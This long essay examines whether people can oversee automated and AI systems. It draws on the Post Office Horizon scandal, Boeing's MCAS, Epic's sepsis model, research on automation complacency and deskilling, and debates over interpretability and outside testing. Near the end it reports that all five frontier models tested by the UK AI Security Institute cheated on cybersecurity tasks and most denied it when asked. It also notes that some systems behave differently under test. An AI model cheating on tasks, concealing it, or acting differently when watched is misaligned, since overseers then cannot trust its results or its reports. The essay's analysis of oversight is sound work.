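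People with no knowledge of software could see that two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed in similar ways within five months, but explaining and repairing the fault required that knowledge. The FAA's review of the aircraft (2022) lists three separate safety issues with MCAS, the flight-control software: its use of one sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the stabiliser. The FAA kept the MAX grounded until November 2020.

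### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before any outside team had published a large test of it.

Unlike Horizon and MCAS, Epic's model was a learned system, with weights derived from past patients' records. It was very simple, taking a weighted sum of facts about the patient, much as a single neuron does with its inputs. A statistician with the formula could have understood it, but Epic kept the model proprietary, so the obstacle for outsiders was mostly secrecy.

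*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital without needing its formula. The study compared the scores the model gave before the onset of sepsis with what happened to the patients. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

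The Michigan team's main measure was the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the team found 0.63. At the team's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays yet missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It also added little to what doctors already knew, identifying just 183 septic patients whom they had failed to treat promptly.

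Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study. A member of the Michigan team accepted that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, but the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he objects that Epic relied on billing codes, which are imprecise and don't mean much to a doctor. So the test required expertise in medicine and statistics, not in the model's internals.

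Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. This strengthens the case for local testing, since a hospital couldn't tell from Epic's figures, or from Michigan's, how well the model would work on its own patients.

Explaining why the model did badly took a little more information. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that one reason was its use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected those suspicions. Noticing this requires knowing the model's inputs and how its developer defined sepsis in the training data, but not its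 weights.

#### What has changed since

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had each adjusted it this way. They also ran the old version on the same patients without showing clinicians the results.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
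|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, though most of its alerts were still false. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's settings could get very different results. The figures may also overstate the model's accuracy, because its alerts can prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study counts as signs of sepsis. However, the rate of sepsis did not noticeably change after the hospitals adopted the model. The study also had to leave out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because they met the criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available.

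The more accurate version of the model was a collection of decision trees, which is harder to read than the weighted sum in the other version. Hospitals had adopted the weighted sum without testing it, so its readability did not protect anyone in this task.

Hospitals may not have learned much from the experience. By August 2025, 731 of them were using version 2, though nobody had yet published an outside test of it across several health systems. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1, four years after the Michigan study measured a fault in it.

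### When results are enough

| | Horizon | MCAS | Epic sepsis model, version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who trusted it** | The Post Office and the courts | The FAA, airlines, pilots and passengers | Hospitals and their doctors |
| **Who could have examined it** | Fujitsu, and the Post Office through Fujitsu | Boeing and the FAA | Epic, and any hospital with good patient records |
| **What exposed the fault** | Error records that a lawsuit brought out | Two crashes and the investigations that followed | A comparison of scores with patients' outcomes |
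| **Did that take knowledge of its inner workings?** | Yes, but mostly knowledge that engineers had already written down | Not to see that something was wrong, but to find the cause | No, though explaining the fault took some knowledge of its inputs and training |

The sepsis model was the easiest to test from outside because a hospital sees thousands of patients a year and can find out whether they had sepsis without using the model. Horizon also had many users, but there was no independent record of what most branches should have held. A researcher with access to every Horizon balance and a record of every conviction might well have concluded, as the Post Office did, that many subpostmasters were thieves.

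The fault in MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, became unmistakable only after people had died. It stayed hidden until a sensor failed, and the plane carried passengers for 17 months before the first fatal crash. In September 2018, anyone judging the plane by its record would have called it safe, and only someone who knew that such powerful software depended on one sensor had a reason to worry.

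Knowledge of how a system works therefore matters most when nobody can check its results independently, or when the first clear failure would be a disaster. A hospital can judge whether a sepsis alert works without this knowledge, because it can check the alert's results independently.

### What carries over to AI

People wrote the rules in Horizon and MCAS, and the systems' engineers could trace a fault to its cause once they looked. The main failure was that this knowledge didn't reach the courts or the FAA. The same could happen with a language model, because its developer may hold test results, incident reports and staff warnings that a regulator never sees. The remedies are also the same: disclosure of known errors, enough qualified staff at the regulator, and protection for employees who speak to it. Some recent laws on AI audits have similar aims.

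But an AI regulator could do all this and still know less about a model than the FAA could have known about MCAS. A competent engineer with full access to Boeing's documents could have learned which sensor MCAS used and how far it could move the stabiliser. A language model's weights don't show so plainly how it works, and its developer may not know either. The effects of repairs are also harder to predict. Engineers could predict fairly well how adding a comparison between two sensors would change MCAS, whereas retraining a language model to remove one fault can change its behaviour elsewhere.

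The legal presumption that a computer was working properly also fits language models badly. Horizon worked properly if its accounts matched the transactions in the branch, but a language model has no comparable specification. It can run exactly as its developer intended and still produce a false statement, so a court that presumed it was working would learn almost nothing about whether to believe its output.

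The sepsis model resembles modern AI more closely because it learned its weights from data, and outside testing worked best in its case. However, it had a single task with a measurable outcome. If a caseworker uses a language model to summarise a family's file, no later event will reliably reveal an omission. The sepsis model also could not detect that researchers were checking it, whereas some systems behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's emissions software did.

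Human overseers were present in all three cases. The third pilot on the first Lion Air flight shows that an overseer can do a lot without understanding the software. Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual, but he recognised its effect and knew which switches would stop it. It would be unwise to count on such interventions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the assumption that pilots react within three seconds dates from the 1960s, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. It doubted that crews still watch as closely now that automation so rarely fails.

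## How does relying on a system change people's ability to check it?

Pilots watch a reliable autopilot less closely than an unreliable one, and most people who supervise machines do the same. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is hard to avoid. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the system and take over when it fails. Both jobs are harder than they look, and automation removes the practice operators need to do them well.

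An experienced operator who controls a plant by hand makes a few smooth adjustments, while someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct. Operators also forget how the plant behaves when they don't use that knowledge. Yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned by running the process by hand, which the next generation would not have done.

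Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has no obvious standard for judging them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most investment in training.

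Later researchers named several effects that her argument combines. *Automation complacency* is the decline in checking that follows when a system is usually right. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a system's suggestions over other evidence, even when the suggestions are wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where someone acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system gave no prompt. *Loss of skill* is a decline in what a person can do without the system. Complacency and loss of skill need different remedies, because a complacent reviewer would find an error if she looked properly, while a reviewer who has lost the skill could look hard and still miss it.

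### Approving without reading

Coding agents, which are language models that write and run code for a user, now provide a lot of evidence about complacency. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes for a whole piece of work. They may sometimes reject a plan because they want something different, but they evidently do read plans.

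Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not what it was measuring. During each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

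The testers had none of their own code at risk, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the late figure may partly reflect the habits of people who click quickly and so see more requests. The company also had a product to promote, an automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, with a catch rate of only 13.6%, asking permission for every command is hardly effective oversight. Users now start a quarter of interactive sessions with the requests switched off.

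People check more carefully after they see a system fail, but perhaps not for long. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) supervised an agent whose work sometimes contained a silent defect. They fixed 12 of 24 defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are small, and the paper treats the pattern as suggestive. Participants were also often highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the outcome of the previous round didn't correct their confidence. If this holds more widely, asking reviewers whether they are checking properly will reveal little.

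### How a better system can let more errors through

Suppose an AI errs in 2% of cases and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so uncaught errors remain in 0.4% of cases. The developer then halves the error rate, but the reviewer, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches only 30% of the errors, and uncaught errors rise to 0.7% of cases. These figures are invented, but they show how making a system more accurate can let more errors through.

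| In 10,000 cases | Before the improvement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the AI makes | 200 (2%) | 100 (1%) |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 160 (80% of them) | 30 (30% of them) |
| Errors that get through | 40 (0.4%) | 70 (0.7%) |

In general, if the AI errs at a rate *e* and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors, the share of cases with an uncaught error is *e* × (1 − *c*). A change from *e*₁ and *c*₁ to *e*₂ and *c*₂ makes things worse when

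(1 − *c*₂) / (1 − *c*₁) > *e*₁ / *e*₂.

More errors get through only if the reviewer's miss rate grows by a larger factor than the AI's error rate shrinks. In the example, the error rate halves, but the miss rate rises from 20% to 70%, a factor of 3.5. To keep the number of missed errors the same, the reviewer would have to catch 60% of the errors the AI still makes.

This effect has a limit, because once the AI errs in fewer than 0.4% of cases, fewer errors get through than at the start even if nobody checks anything. The effect matters most where reviewers were good at catching errors to begin with. In Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, which raised the miss rate only from 83% to 95%. An agent that issued about 13% fewer dangerous commands would make up for that. A fall from 50% to 9%, as in *Looks Fine to Me*, would cancel out a 45% reduction in errors.

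Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which human inspectors missed rare targets disproportionately often. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. The share caught could fall even if reviewers stayed just as attentive, because a developer may fix the obvious errors first and leave the subtle ones.

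The calculation treats all errors as equally serious and leaves out the correct outputs that reviewers wrongly overrule. It also omits the number of cases, which may matter more than either. In *Flow-by-Flow*'s example, AI-assisted development triples the number of applications a review agency receives. Even if better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by 50%.

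### Wrong advice and missing warnings

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured how often mammogram readers found cancers that an AI tool had missed, with and without the tool. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they examined the same images with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

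The tool's false alarms did not have the same effect. In 14 cases it marked something in a healthy breast, and the readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the tool, compared with 21% without it. They seem to have assessed the areas it marked and felt reassured when it marked nothing. The harm from a missing mark is hard to notice at work because there is nothing on the screen to disagree with. A developer could make the tool mark more areas, but AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 with four or more.

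This was a small pilot study, and the researchers deliberately overrepresented the tool's mistakes in the test, so it can't show whether the tool does harm overall. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that with AI support, radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This shift in attention may explain both results, because looking where the tool points saves effort when the tool is right but makes readers less likely to see a cancer elsewhere.

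Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an earlier experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced readers, though less than they misled beginners. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check independently. These are often the cases where an employer would most want a second opinion.

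There is less evidence from ordinary practice, and it is somewhat more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which some doctors received a language model's assessment of a patient before the consultation. An analysis found their notes barely distinguishable from those of doctors who had no such help, so they probably weren't copying the assessments. But this similarity doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a seriously wrong assessment.

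### Do experts lose their skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using an AI tool to spot polyps, with the tool on for some days and off for others. In the three months before the tool arrived, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI.

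The doctors knew when the tool was off, and the study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so something else may have changed between them. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal changes or differences between the patients could still explain the decline. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods.

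If the tool did cause the decline, the doctors may have become complacent rather than deskilled. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it would be surprising if they lost their skill in three months. They may instead have got used to the tool pointing things out, and searched less thoroughly even when it was off. An employer might be able to reverse that fairly quickly.

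A newer trial found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of procedures before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, but the apparent lasting gain almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctor did each procedure. Some of these doctors did very few procedures in the last phase.

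The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% after adjustment, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 47%. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp fell by 7%, and the interval ran from a fall of 24% to a rise of 12%. A fall of perhaps 15% would fit both intervals. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, which are presumably the easiest to miss. But an editorial about a further study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study's results a reassuring signal. For now, the evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse is weak.

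### Learning with AI help

There is stronger evidence that people who learn a task with AI learn less about it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run for Anthropic, with 52 programmers, most of whom had at least four years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library, without AI, that tested whether they could read code, find faults in it and explain the concepts.

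Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some members spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them.

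How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Programmers who handed over the work entirely finished in an average of 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. Those who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Those who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix their errors took the longest, at 31 minutes, and scored the lowest, at 24%. These comparisons are much less reliable than the main result. The 26 people with AI chose their own way of working, so the more curious programmers might have scored well anyway. They also split into six patterns, so some patterns can have included only a few people.

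The trial covers about an hour of learning, so it can't show whether the gap would close with experience. Two other studies have similar but inconclusive results. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that people who asked for AI help performed worse once it was gone, and that they asked more often when help was cheap. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice records looked more like AI use generally improved more slowly, but this wasn't true of programmers linked to the rosters of elite contests. Perhaps strong students use AI to add to their practice, while others use it to avoid practising.

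*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is slow to develop. Companies that run AI services have millions of usage records but no measure of what users learned, while the experiments that do measure learning have about a thousand participants at most.

Bainbridge's worry about the next generation therefore looks better founded than the fear that today's experts are forgetting what they know. A profession might not notice the problem for years, because the people reviewing the AI's work would still be those who had learned to do that work themselves.

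### Do explanations help reviewers?

If reviewers struggle because they see only a system's conclusions, showing them its reasons might help. Bainbridge thought that an operator who has to monitor a computer's decisions in detail must be able to follow its methods, even if that makes the computer less efficient.

Experiments with earlier AI systems gave little support to the idea that seeing how a model works, or reading explanations of its answers, helps people catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a model. People who could see the model's simple formula were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, apparently because the formula gave them too much to take in. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*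 (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether or not it was correct, on tasks such as law-school admission questions.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors. The researchers gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, some with predictions from a deliberately biased model. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI, and the biased predictions lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added images highlighting what had influenced the model, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the level without AI, and this small improvement could have been due to chance.

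Language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose, which ought to be easier to evaluate than a formula or a highlighted image. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this with 101 American radiologists and 20 cases in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). One group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three formats.

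| Format of the advice | How often the model was right | Change in radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses, with short reasons | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

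Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors, but their own figures cast doubt on this. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who received hardly any explanation. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so some of the improvement came from better advice. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. That test was strict because it excluded the cases in which the formats differed most. Still, the experiment provides clearer evidence that the reasoning improved the model's advice than that it helped doctors check it.

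A format that looks careful may still narrow what people consider. The ranked list of five diagnoses seems to encourage doctors to weigh several possibilities, as they are used to doing, but it may have discouraged them from thinking of diagnoses that weren't on it.

People who supervise agents have a similar problem on a larger scale, because an agent may take dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how to present those steps. Participants using an existing display that listed the steps in detail missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

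An explanation probably helps a reviewer most when it points to something she can check for herself. If a model's explanation is that the scan shows a mass in the left kidney, a radiologist can look for the mass on the scan. A fluent account of why the diagnosis is likely gives her only more of the model's output, and it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

### Handlers instead of engineers

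In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood proposes familiarity with a system as a different substitute for understanding its mechanism. He observes that soldiers work with dogs they can't fully predict and whose minds they can't inspect, but a good handler knows from long experience when the dog is likely to misbehave. Wood thinks people who use opaque AI in war or medicine should likewise see themselves as handlers, and that familiarity can provide much of what knowledge of the mechanism would.

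Under this proposal, handlers would start working with a system before its training ended. They would learn what data it trained on, watch the mistakes it made and try to trick it into making more. In the field they would decide when conditions were safe enough to use it and answer for the results. Afterwards they would help technicians diagnose faults and have a say in any retraining. Wood expects explanations and technical knowledge to make a handler who is familiar with the system better, but he denies that a handler needs to know mechanically why the system does what it does.

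The proposal's most useful feature is that handlers see a system fail many times before anyone depends on it. Ordinary users mostly see it succeed, which makes them complacent. The proposal also makes one person clearly responsible, which might encourage her to refuse an unsafe use. Wood and Rebera add in their companion paper that judgement is a finite resource. This fits how Claude Code's users examine plans but approve individual commands with little scrutiny.

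Wood acknowledges that the comparison fails in some ways. One dog's mistake usually doesn't spread to other dogs, but a fault in networked software can affect many weapons at once. Soldiers can also grow too fond of machines, and he cites a report of one who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. He calls the proposal a sketch and says only empirical research can settle how explanations affect a handler's intuition.

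Familiarity can increase trust without improving prediction. Wood notes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but he concedes in a footnote that owners aren't always as good as psychologists at predicting what the animals will do. A handler who has worked safely with a system for two years may have learned its habits or may have stopped looking for its faults, and her gut feeling about it could be equally strong either way.

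A handler's intuition also depends on cues. A frightened dog shows its fear, and people have had thousands of years to learn the signs. A language model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, so its handler may get no cue that the sentence is false. A company may also replace a model within months, unlike a dog, and the handler would then have to find out which of her instincts still applied.

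Most front-line overseers could not attend a system's training. A military unit might manage this for a targeting system built for its own use, but a caseworker can't spend months at the company that trains a general-purpose language model. She could still do the most valuable part, which is trying to make the finished system fail on files like her own, and repeat this whenever the model changed. This would prepare her well, but not for faults that she and her colleagues never thought to test for.

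### What front-line overseers need to know

Little of this evidence suggests that front-line overseers should study weights and activations. The mammogram readers who missed cancers needed to search the whole image, as they had six weeks earlier, and Anthropic's testers needed to read the command in front of them. Studying a model's internals might reveal which errors to expect, but a specialist can do that and warn the overseers.

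Above all, overseers need to be able to do the task themselves, at least well enough to recognise a bad result. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator if that isn't practical. A hospital could do the same by having doctors read some scans before seeing the AI's result. This matters more for trainees, because they may have no earlier skill to maintain.

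Reviewers also need to know how the system fails in their own setting, including what it tends to leave out. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions could reduce automation bias. Accountability will help only if reviewers have enough time and something to check against. Even where the law requires a human reviewer, the employer decides how many cases she sees each day. Checking an agent's work after it finishes may come too late or reveal too little, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they act. That makes it more important to interrupt supervisors only for decisions that deserve attention.

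Employers should also measure how many errors their reviewers catch, since reviewers' confidence is a poor guide. Bainbridge warned that deliberately making a system fail more often would destroy operators' trust in it. Anthropic's experiment suggests the safer method of occasionally inserting a harmless false output and recording who notices. Without this measurement, an organisation that installs a more accurate model can't tell whether fewer errors are getting through.

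Auditors will still have to catch some faults, because even an alert reviewer who sees one file at a time can't tell that a model is refusing slightly too many applicants from one district.

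## Can outside testing and a good track record replace understanding?

An auditor can find such a pattern without seeing the model's weights. She could give the model thousands of invented applications, change only the applicant's district and compare the refusal rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 22%, at the usual 5% significance level, she would need at most about 6,500 applications from each district, which a computer can run quickly. If outside evidence like this is good enough for most purposes, overseers need careful testers and honest records, and they don't have to wait for anyone to explain how neural networks work.

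### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London gave a well-known version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone showed how it relieves pain, and they have given lithium to patients with bipolar disorder for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. They were right to, because patients got better. London thinks medicine should judge AI systems the same way, because patients get worse care if hospitals choose a less accurate system in order to have one they can explain.

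Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. In the 1980s many heart-attack survivors took encainide or flecainide to suppress irregular heartbeats. Such heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. Debra Echt and colleagues tested this in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991), randomly assigning 1,498 patients to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. Doctors knew how the drugs affected the heartbeat, but they needed a trial to learn that the drugs increased the risk of death.

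London wants hospitals to use a system only for tasks on which somebody has shown it to be accurate, so a good score on an unrelated test isn't enough. A program that reads mammograms can meet that condition, but a general language model mostly can't, because people use it for tasks that nobody listed in advance.

One reply to the drug analogy is that drug trials depend heavily on specialists. Before any patient takes a new drug, chemists check its purity, toxicologists test it on animals, and pharmacologists estimate a safe dose and predict how it will interact with other medicines. Regulators employ people who can evaluate this work. Only the final comparison of patients' outcomes doesn't depend on knowing how the drug acts in the body.

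Partial knowledge of a mechanism also helps researchers decide which harms to look for. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, reached the market in 1999. That year Brendan McAdam, Garret FitzGerald and colleagues reported that a drug of the same type reduces the body's production of prostacyclin, which helps prevent blood clots. This suggested a danger to the heart. In 2004 a trial with about 2,600 participants found heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events in 46 people taking rofecoxib and 26 taking a placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug. Knowledge of the mechanism gave researchers an early warning, but they needed the trial to measure the danger.

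The drug analogy shows that a society can reasonably use a product whose mechanism is unknown, but only when specialists study whatever they can and test the rest. A drug is also easier to test than a language model in one respect, because the molecule in the pharmacy is the same as the one in the trial and can't respond to being tested.

### A record of being right

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek offer a more general defence in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They accept Humphreys's point that nobody can follow everything a computer simulation does, but deny that this makes its results untrustworthy. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People with good eyesight can justifiably believe there is a chair in front of them without knowing any optics. Durán and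 Formanek argue that scientists can likewise be justified in believing the results of a reliable simulation.

Somebody still needs evidence that the simulation is reliable, and they list four sources of it:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- **Robustness analysis.** Scientists check whether different models of the same thing agree.
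- **History.** They look at where similar methods have succeeded and failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** People who know the field judge how the simulation was made and whether its results make sense.

Durán and Formanek's approach does not fully replace specialists, because verification requires someone to examine the program. For a language model, there are also no equations from physics or economics to check it against, and expert knowledge of how language exchanges work is a poor substitute. Overseers of language models therefore have to rely more on validation and track record than the climate scientists or engineers Durán and Formanek discuss.

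A track record is useful only if someone counted the failures. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, seemed to have a good record for years because the Post Office blamed the software's errors on subpostmasters.

Philosophers have also long pressed reliabilists on the generality problem, which is that how reliable a process is can depend on how broadly it is described. Suppose a chatbot answers 99% of tax questions correctly, but only 70% of those about partnerships. Both figures are accurate, so whether the chatbot counts as reliable for someone asking about a partnership depends on which one is used. The relevant category is fairly obvious for a sepsis alert, but a language model needs a separate record for every kind of question, and most of those records don't exist yet.

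### Interaction without inspection

Max Shen, then at the biotechnology company Genentech, goes further than London. In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) argues that being able to run a black box at will is necessary and sufficient for trusting it, while interpretability, meaning research that explains a model from its internals, is neither. Shen treats an AI system as a tool and trust as a prediction that it will do a particular job on a particular kind of data. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines this way. Describing the machinery without running it wouldn't be enough, much as seeing a model's formula for apartment prices didn't help people notice its bad estimates.

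The prediction is straightforward when testers have plenty of cases from the setting where people will use the system. Shen accepts that testers without enough of these cases have to infer its behaviour from other evidence. Shen also grants that interpretability can reduce the amount of data a tester needs and help when nobody has specified the job precisely. Those are substantial concessions for a general-purpose model, whose users rarely specify the job precisely.

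Warren von Eschenbach disagrees with the basic claim, arguing in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (2021) that transparency is a necessary condition for trust. But he also thinks that methods for opening the black box do little for most observers, and that it is better to improve the larger system of people and institutions around the AI. This leaves open what has to be transparent. For example, anyone can read the trials of lithium, even though patients who take it can't see how it works. If published tests and accountable testers count as transparency, von Eschenbach and London could agree about most cases. They would still disagree about a system that passed excellent tests if its makers had no idea why.

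The behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the geneticist Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, propose judging AI systems the way people judge each other. People can't inspect each other's brains, so they ask for reasons, vary the circumstances, point out contradictions and see whether the answers stay consistent over time. They do this even though psychologists have found that humans often make up plausible reasons for their actions afterwards. Chater and Myers would keep questioning an AI system after it goes into use.

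They concede that a system could answer coherently and still deceive, and there is recent evidence that questioning has limits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, looked for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five models cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. UK AISI caught the cheating by examining what the models did, not by asking them, and it regards its counts as lower bounds. Inconsistencies are also easier to interpret in a human witness, who risks their reputation by lying and shares much of the questioner's psychology.

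### How many tests are enough?

Even ideal tests leave some doubt, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate *p*, and a tester runs it on *n* independent cases. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it does pass them all, the tester can rule out any failure rate that would have made such a clean run very unlikely, which by convention means a chance below 5%. The highest rate she can't rule out is the one for which

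(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

According to the statistical rule of three, a tester needs about three million tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in a million.

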